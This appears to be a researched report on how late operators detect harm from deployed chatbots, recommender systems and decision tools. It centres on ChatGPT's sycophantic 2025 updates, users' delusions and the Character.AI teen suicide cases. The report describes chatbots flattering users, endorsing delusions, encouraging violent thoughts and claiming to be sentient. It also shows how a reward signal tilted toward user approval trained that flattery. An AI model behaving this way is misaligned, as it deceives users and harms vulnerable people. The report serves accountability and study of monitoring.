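# Delayed detection of harm from deployed AI: chatbots, recommender systems and automated decision tools

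## What monitoring a deployed AI system means, and how detection lag is measured

A deployed AI system is one in use on real people, not one still being tested. Its operator is the company or agency that runs it and can change it or switch it off. Deployed systems sometimes harm the people they affect, and operators have often learned of the harm months or years after it began, from a journalist, a court or an outside researcher. Monitoring is the regular measurement of what a deployed system does and what happens to the people it affects, and it shortens that delay when done well. It relies on signals, which are recorded signs that harm may be occurring, such as a complaint, an appeal, a flagged message or a shift in a statistic. Because a signal doesn't prove harm by itself, someone has to investigate it.

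What happens to people is much harder to measure than what the system does. In health care, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track whether a product stays stable and whether its behaviour drifts, while the organisations that adopt it check that it is safe in use. Tracking patients' health outcomes remains a long-term hope, partly because separate organisations hold the data.

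### Three kinds of system, and where their harm appears

A chatbot replies to one person, and usually nobody else reads the reply. Any harm appears in that person's life, and occasionally in the lives of people nearby, as a worsening illness, for example, or a bad decision based on false advice. The operator may have a log of the conversation but normally has no record of what happened afterward.

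A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks the posts, videos, groups or accounts that each user sees. Every user gets a different selection, so no user can tell what the system is doing overall. The system may harm people who have never opened the app, for instance when false rumours about a minority spread through other people's feeds.

An automated decision tool may assign a person a fraud risk score, a debt or a place in the queue for treatment. An official or clinician may see that output, but the person typically sees only its consequences, such as a letter demanding money or the lack of a referral, and may not know that a computer was involved. The harm shows up in bank balances, health records and appeals.

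Of the eight cases below, three concern chatbots, two concern recommender systems and three concern decision tools.

### The five dates

Each case has five dates, which a letter can stand for:

- **H**: the harm begins.
- **S**: somebody records the first signal.
- **R**: the operator recognises the harm.
- **A**: the operator acts effectively against it.
- **P**: the public or a regulator learns of it.

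Two subtractions then give the measures that matter most:

detection lag = R − H

response lag = A − R

Suppose a hospital's scoring software starts to pass over a group of sick patients on 1 March (H). A nurse files a complaint on 1 May (S), the hospital accepts on 1 November (R) that the software is at fault, and it withdraws the software on 1 December. The detection lag is eight months and the response lag is one month. The detection lag consists of two months when nobody had a problem on record (S − H) and six months when the complaint was on file but the hospital had not yet accepted that the software was at fault (R − S). P can fall anywhere after H. Outsiders knew first if P comes before R, while a P long after R means the operator knew for some time before the public did.

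Public health already measures detection lag this way. Under its 7-1-7 target, health services should detect an outbreak within seven days of it emerging, notify the authorities within one more day and complete the early response within a further seven. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* computes each interval by subtracting one date from the next. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to mid-2025. Of the 1,299 with usable dates, health workers detected 85% within seven days. Disease surveillance has big advantages over AI monitoring, because doctors know what measles looks like and have somewhere to report it.

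H is often hard to determine because a harm that builds gradually has no first day, and some harms, such as hate speech, existed long before the system did. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024* sets out how the 7-1-7 method handles this problem for diseases. If a disease is new to an area, the date of emergence is the day the first known patient fell ill, and if it is always present, the date is the day cases rose above the usual level by an amount fixed in advance. Under the same rule for AI, H is the day the first person was harmed if the harm is new, or the day the harm rose above its earlier rate by a preset amount if it is not.

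R has a different difficulty, which is that a company is not one mind. An engineer may warn of a problem a year before any executive accepts it, and where the records show both dates, both are worth having. Some operators never accept that the harm occurred. R then has no date at all, and the detection lag has only a lower bound. As for A, a measure that leaves the harm running does not count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point to a similar ambiguity in the European Commission's report template, where the "end date" of an incident could mean the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. (An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system caused or contributed to harm.)

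Records of AI incidents often lack the dates needed to measure detection lag. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures in their filings, could use a start date for only 4,276 of 9,001 incidents. The choice of date affects conclusions about blame. When the study instead dated every incident by its entry in the record, 106 more incidents counted as risks the company had already disclosed, because filings made after the harm began but before the entry date were counted as prior disclosures.

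Even where dates exist, they mostly measure the wait until publication. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mean delay of 170 days between event and report for 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles, and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. A few very late reports can raise a mean, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is still large. Much of it is probably because deepfakes are usually public as soon as somebody posts them. Most of the harms in the eight cases were not public from the start.

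### Why testing before release misses harm

Operators test their systems before release, but a trial can be too small to reveal rare harms. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. The same system would seriously harm about 10,000 people if it were released to 100 million.

Trials are also short, and medicine has the longest record of harms discovered late. Alvaro, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, report that it took 39 years to recognise that aspirin could cause stomach bleeding, and another 20 for this to become public knowledge. A more recent example is the drug rofecoxib, which US regulators approved in 1999 and which quickly became a best-seller. Larger trials later showed that it raised the risk of heart disease, and it left the market. *Assessing short-term risk of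 ischemic stroke in relation to all prescribed medications* attributes such late discoveries to the design of approval trials, which are usually just large enough to detect the expected benefit. They also tend to leave out old people, children and patients with several illnesses, so their participants differ from the people who later take the drug. Similarly, a chatbot's testers probably include few teenagers in crisis.

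AI systems differ from drugs in two ways that affect monitoring. A pill stays the same after approval, but an operator can change a chatbot overnight, and the earlier test was then of a product no longer in use. An AI operator can also record every interaction with its product, which could give it far better data than any drug company can collect.

Even with more people and more time, a monitoring team would not find a harm that nobody has thought to look for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But they scored about as well as the originals on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, so a developer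 who relied on those scores would have missed the problem.

Companies with large products can also run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the operator compares them with users of the old one. Because these tests run on real users, often a great many, they largely avoid the problems of small samples and untypical testers. But a test can end within days, and it compares only what the operator has chosen to measure. Often that is an engagement metric, which measures how much people use or react to a product, such as the number of clicks or the share of users who come back each day.

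### Why harm goes unseen after release

An engagement metric is a proxy, something easy to measure that is used in place of what matters. Medical cost is a proxy for medical need, and daily use is a proxy for whether a product does people any good. A proxy is harmless while it tracks what it stands for, but it can stop doing so. A lonely person who has grown dependent on a chatbot opens it more often, and an enraging falsehood draws more comments than a dull correction. Both look like improvement on the operator's charts. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title as the name for the general condition in which a system is failing while every measurement in place looks normal.

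Averages hide harm too. If satisfaction drops from 80% to 20% among one in 200 users, the overall figure falls by 0.3 percentage points, which most analysts would attribute to noise. Only someone who looked at that group separately would notice. When the outcome comes months later, as with a missed diagnosis or a debt that leads to an eviction, the person is usually no longer in the operator's data.

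Chatbot conversations are a special case because they are private. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that users expect this privacy, so direct monitoring needs either consent or a way to anonymise the data. The usual compromise is a classifier, a program that sorts items such as messages into categories and usually gives a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold, the score above which a flagged item leads to action, such as a review by a member of staff. A lower threshold catches more dangerous messages but also produces more false positives, items flagged although nothing is wrong, which staff also have to read.

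Much of what goes wrong with deployed chatbots stays hidden from outsiders. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often in 2024 chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who had sought support. A public incident database, built mainly from news reports, held two matching cases, while the paper's estimate, based on OpenAI's published figures and counts of users, was about 2.4 million conversations. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's, and most of those conversations presumably did not end in injury. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still have been about 24,000 such conversations, compared with two cases in the database.

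Self-driving cars allow a firmer check, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the same kind of news-based database. In more than half of the months they examined, the database contained no incidents, while the mandatory reports showed up to 22 collisions a month, so an empty database is weak evidence of safety.

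### Three ways to fail

Long lags come from three different failures, and each one stretches a different interval between the dates.

**No signal was collected.** This lengthens the time from H to S. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Bajaj reviewed 36 public incidents and classed 19 as silent, meaning that no alert fired and the failure was found through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. That proportion is weak evidence, because it rests on one researcher's reading of a small, hand-picked sample. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) covers a related problem, faults in the service itself,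 and found that engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Engineers build monitors to catch such faults, and harm to users is surely harder to detect.

Bajaj also distinguishes between failures that no available measurement could have revealed and failures for which a suitable measurement existed but nobody had installed it. The distinction matters for blame, and the second kind was more common in Bajaj's sample of deployed systems.

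**A signal was collected but not read.** The delay here is between S and R. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm that set the hours of home care for disabled people in Arkansas. It drastically cut many people's hours although their health had not changed, and they complained. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software, which mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries.

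Reviewing signals one at a time may not be enough. Hoffmann's other example is software that a testing company used to detect cheating in an English exam for immigrants to Britain, by checking whether the same voice appeared on several recordings. The software flagged 97% of the tests. Staff invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, each after two people agreed, and the government then cancelled visas. Staff examined individual flags, but apparently nobody questioned the overall rate, which should have cast doubt on the software at once.

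**A signal was read but not acted on.** The operator reached R but not A. Sometimes the cause is disorganisation. One participant in the workshops behind *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly. Incentives can also be the cause. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. This is the most serious of the three failures because the operator knew. It is also the hardest to prove from outside, because the proof is usually in internal messages.

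### What counts as evidence

The sources for the eight cases therefore differ in strength. An official inquiry ranks highest, since it can often compel witnesses and documents and establish what an operator knew and when. A company's admission is strong evidence against it, although the company chooses what to admit. Peer-reviewed studies are usually the best guide to whether a system caused harm and to how many people, but researchers seldom see internal records and can say little about R. Journalism often provides the first public account, and its weight depends largely on whether others can check the documents behind it. An allegation in a lawsuit ranks lowest, because it is one side's account and no court has yet tested it. Allegations are marked as such below, with the company's denial where there is one. This order has exceptions, since a legal complaint may reproduce internal emails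 that, if genuine, can date the operator's knowledge better than any study.

The dates do not establish whether the system caused the harm. Hoffmann counts a case as AI harm only if there is a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm that occurred. A decision tool that sends out a false debt easily meets this test because the debt is itself the harm. People who use a chatbot or scroll through a feed may also be affected by their family, their history and other sources of information, so how much the system contributed can remain in dispute long after all five dates are known.

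## ChatGPT's over-agreeable updates of 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released at least two updates to ChatGPT that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of truth or of the users' own interests. The flattery was obvious, and OpenAI withdrew the second update within days. Over the same months, some users were developing delusions in long private conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI took much longer to address that.

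### How the April update became sycophantic

Both updates changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text, train it further on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score each response, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

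For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It had good reason to, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say what the primary signal was or how much influence that signal lost.

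A hypothetical example shows how a shift in weights can do this. Suppose a user describes a poor business idea. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody intended to reward it.

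The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it on its own. The company later found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that it did so broadly. In an earlier statement, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

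### The release decision

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material without users, and the results generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that the company then tried a handful of candidate versions on some of its users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

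The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judged the versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which measure whether people like a model. HH's training had rewarded it for much the same thing, so extra flattery would tend to improve its test results.

OpenAI asks experienced employees to talk to each new model before release, an exercise it informally calls a vibe check, and some of them said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But according to three employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a fairly specific warning.

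No deployment test measured sycophancy, so the testers had no number to weigh against the good A/B results. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related matters, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that research part of the release process. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. This was the more blameworthy of Bajaj's two kinds of blindness because a suitable test existed.

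OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it had liked it, and later said that releasing it "was the wrong call". The decision is easy to understand, since a few testers' impressions conflicted with favourable data from real users. But OpenAI had no firm rule that allowed such impressions to delay a launch. It has since promised to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

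OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had accepted that there was a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The detection lag was three days and the response lag was one or two days.

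### The slower harm

OpenAI had seen signs of a more serious problem in March, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and was revealing deep truths about the universe. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar". The emails were enthusiastic. This kind of harm is hard to detect partly because someone whose delusion a chatbot supports is often delighted with the chatbot and will presumably press thumbs-up.

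The April rollback did not solve this problem. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Altman had written on the social platform X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding, so OpenAI made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people a day. Some of the March emails may well have arrived before GG was released, in which case the problem predated both updates.

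Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and that he should warn national security agencies. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose case the next section covers, died in April 2025.

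OpenAI did not see the scale of the harm because its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Staff had raised the risk in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's technology then powered Replika, an app in which people create AI companions, and some employees worried about users who had come to depend on them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

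OpenAI had recognised the harm by June 2025 at the latest, when its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was presenting his team's work on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. In August the company released a new default model, GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The five dates for the two harms compare as follows.

| Date | Flattery after the April update | Delusions in private conversations |
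|---|---|---|
| H: harm begins | 24 April 2025 | Unknown, probably by March 2025 |
| S: first signal | Before release, from testers | March 2025 at the latest, from users' emails |
| R: OpenAI recognises the harm | 27 April 2025 | Between March and June 2025 |
| A: OpenAI acts effectively | 28 April 2025 | August to October 2025, for the default model |
| P: the public learns of it | 25 April 2025 | By August 2025 |

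The date H is missing for the delusions because people had delusions long before chatbots, and OpenAI had no earlier rate to compare with.

The difference between days and months comes mostly from how visible each harm was. One screenshot was enough to show the flattery, and most people who were flattered could recognise it. Delusions develop more slowly. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a minority of users appear to drift towards them over days or weeks, so a test of single replies can easily miss the change. Friends and relatives may notice that somebody is becoming ill, but they usually cannot see the conversation, and OpenAI's ratings came only from users.

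### What OpenAI measured afterwards

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were in distress. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and an estimated 0.15% might be unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally.

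To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and analysed a sample of real conversations after GPT-5's release. Rare conditions are hard to count this way. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI had to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, so the true share could be lower than 0.07%. It could also be higher if the system misses people who express delusions indirectly. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially and that later ones might not be comparable. Some users also fall into more than one category, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

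Even a perfect count would not show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed. Some share of any population has psychosis or mania in a given week, and this base rate would appear in ChatGPT's data even if the chatbot did no harm. OpenAI also took its sample after GPT-4o had stopped being the default model, so the figures cannot show whether the spring of 2025 was worse.

The same publication reports an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version, dated 15 August. OpenAI chose hard conversations and defined the desired behaviour itself, so neither score measures behaviour in ordinary use. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of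 the time. The low August score still suggests that GPT-5 only partly fixed the problem when it came out. Effective action arguably dates from the update of 3 October, whose tests OpenAI describes in an addendum to GPT-5's safety documentation, rather than from GPT-5's release.

### The trial of 981 people

OpenAI had also run an experiment on how ChatGPT affects its users, which it published a month before releasing HH. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, one for each combination of format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and topic (anything the participant liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one). Questionnaires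 measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, but this advantage faded with heavier use. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. Across all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

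This last finding is the most relevant to HH, but it is a correlation. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk, and people having a bad month may have used the chatbot more. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the reason. The participants were also light users, averaging about five minutes a day, with 28 minutes for the heaviest user, whereas some people in the Times investigation talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. Delusions were not among the four outcomes the study set out to measure.

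Still, OpenAI chose HH partly because people came back to it more often, shortly after its own researchers had linked heavier use to worse outcomes. That link was a good reason to investigate a rising return rate before counting it as a success, though it didn't prove harm.

### Do chatbots cause delusions?

A chatbot might set off psychosis in someone who was well, worsen an illness that was already developing, or have no effect on a person who falls ill for other reasons while using it. It is hard to tell from news reports which of these happened. ChatGPT has so many users that some would have a first psychotic episode while using it even if it played no part, and journalists tend to hear about the cases in which its replies were bizarre.

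Hospital records give a more systematic view. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. They looked for mentions of AI among patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and found 28 whose chatbot use, they judged, had made their psychosis worse. In 18 cases, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In only three cases, it seemed to have brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. In six more, the AI itself had become the focus of the delusion, and one case fitted no category.

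For 17 of the 28, this was a first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients who had used AI harmlessly. The researchers favour the explanation that people are especially vulnerable to a validating chatbot early in a psychotic illness. This seems more likely than chatbots starting the illness, since 16 of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before and so were already unwell in some way.

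Of the study's 28 cases, 24 entered the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was unusually harmful, because more than half of the study period came after the release, and chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were both growing. The total is probably too low, since doctors can only record chatbot use that they hear about. The similarity that Bergson and colleagues note between their prevalence of 0.013% and OpenAI's estimates means little, because their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users or messages in a week.

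Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark found similar evidence in the files of roughly 54,000 patients with mental illness. Futurism reported that 181 notes mentioned chatbots and that, in 38 patients, the notes suggested a chatbot may have done harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study and had predicted such cases in 2023, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbot use appears to contribute significantly to consolidating delusions, but that knowledge in the area is still limited.

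Individual cases show how hard it can be to separate a chatbot's effects from other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but he was diagnosed with a manic episode brought on by substances. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He improved little in six weeks on medication, while he came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have held back his recovery, but withdrawal from other people is also a common symptom of the illness.

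*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Many of the participants came from a support group, so they do not represent users in general. The study also did not compare these conversations with ordinary ones, which may contain plenty of flattery too.

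On balance, the evidence favours the explanation that chatbots worsen psychosis over the other two. Transcripts in which chatbots repeatedly endorse a delusion fit poorly with the idea that they are merely present, and the claim that they cause psychosis in healthy people rests on very few cases. Some reviewers are more cautious. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the reports cannot establish that chatbots either cause or worsen psychosis, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that six of its seven articles on the subject were conceptual. Proof is indeed missing, and the most direct test, randomly assigning people prone to psychosis to a flattering chatbot, would plainly be unethical.

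### GPT-4o and ChatGPT's safeguards since 2025

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day (OpenAI, 2026), but that is many people for a product of this size. For them, the response came about eleven months after the puzzling emails. Until 14 January 2027, outside developers can build on two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, which predate the 2025 updates, according to OpenAI's list of retiring models.

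The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" to all staff and wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the message, which linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

How much safer the newer models are depends on the test. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, one rater noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me", while another saw GPT-5 calm a user's delusional impulses. But a third rater described GPT-5 redirecting the user and reinforcing the delusion in the same sentence. *DelusionEval* (2026) used a harder test, in which chatbots continued real conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. Current chatbots still showed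 harmful behaviours, and neither newer nor larger models were consistently better. These conversations had often gone wrong long before the tested model's turn, so the results are better evidence of how well chatbots rescue a user from a spiral than of how likely they are to start one.

Courts and regulators are now examining what OpenAI knew. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT caused dependency, delusions and suicide. A California court has since combined a number of mental health cases into one proceeding. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgement and argues that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. On 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*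 (2026).

OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models and developed tests that simulate long conversations. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. The company also now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and adults can name a person for it to alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), trained staff review each case before an alert goes out, and the company aims to complete the review in under an hour.

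Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to carry short safety notes from one conversation to the next, which should help with dangers that build up slowly. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The alerts to a trusted contact cover only self-harm. A user who becomes convinced over several weeks that he has discovered a world-changing formula, but never mentions hurting anyone, would probably trigger neither the notes nor an alert.

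## Two teenagers' deaths and what the chatbot companies' systems recorded

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, about seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. Both families sued, alleging that the chatbots had contributed to the deaths. Character.AI apparently had no means of responding to suicidal language while Sewell was using it, whereas the Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages.

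### Character.AI's safeguards before and after the lawsuit

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reports her allegation that he became noticeably withdrawn within four or five months of starting to use the app. Tech Justice Law, one of two legal groups representing the family, alleges that no meaningful safeguard activated when he told a character about suicidal thoughts, and that the character kept returning to the subject. Character.AI expressed its condolences and said it took users' safety very seriously, but asked the court to dismiss the case.

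Character.AI's statement partly supports the allegation about safeguards. The company said it had introduced numerous safety measures "over the past six months", according to Axios' *Florida mom sues Character.AI over her teen son's death* (2024). One was a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention lifeline when they type certain terms. The pop-up therefore dates from late April 2024 at the earliest, about two months after Sewell died. The company also appointed a head of trust and safety during those six months, according to a summary of its blog post by Blockchain.News. Its rules prohibited content that promotes self-harm, but such a rule does not alert anyone to a user in distress.

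Character.AI also did not verify users' ages, though it rated its app unsuitable for children under 13 (under 16 in the European Union). Another mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Apple's store rated the app 12+ in 2023. Enforcing the minimum age would not have kept Sewell out, since he was old enough under the company's American rule. Knowing his age would have helped only if the app had treated teenagers differently from adults, and Character.AI did not have a separate model for teenagers until December 2024.

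| Date | Death and litigation | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | No known response to suicidal language |
| Late April to October 2024 | | Lifeline pop-up |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia files her complaint | Character.AI announces model changes for minors and better detection |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Separate model for under-18s |
| October to November 2025 | Several suits pending | Ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, with age checks |

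The pop-up came before the lawsuit, so the filing cannot have prompted it, although the death may have. The next set of changes is harder to interpret because Character.AI announced it on the day Garcia filed. Such changes take more than a day to plan, but a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to announce them quickly. The separate model came later, and the company said it had developed the model within the past month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Journalists were also adding to the pressure. Futurism had found user-made characters that openly invited people to discuss suicidal thoughts, which breached the company's terms. Character.AI could presumably have found them by searching its catalogue.

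### The ban on minors, the settlement and the bankruptcy

In late October 2025, a year after Garcia's lawsuit and 20 months after Sewell's death, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. A spokesperson told NBC News that users whose age was in doubt would have to verify it through an outside company to get the adult version. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for Garcia, said that the ban would never have happened if she had not come forward. He has an interest in saying so, and the company was also under pressure from further lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven chatbot companies, both reported by Fortune (2025), and from a law on companion chatbots that California had just passed.

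In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, an expert said that some suicidal behaviour had followed the abrupt loss of a chatbot, and urged parents to watch their children closely when the ban took effect in November.

On 21 May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes that she let most of the claims proceed and did not accept the company's free-speech defence. In January 2026, before any trial, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several similar ones without disclosing the terms. So no court has decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death, and the public has learned much less about Character.AI's internal records than a trial would probably have revealed.

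On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It had debts of more than $50 million and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company mainly blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

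The bankruptcy raised the question of who would get the users' conversations. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their notice reserved the states' right to object to a sale but was not itself a formal objection.

### What the Raines allege that OpenAI recorded

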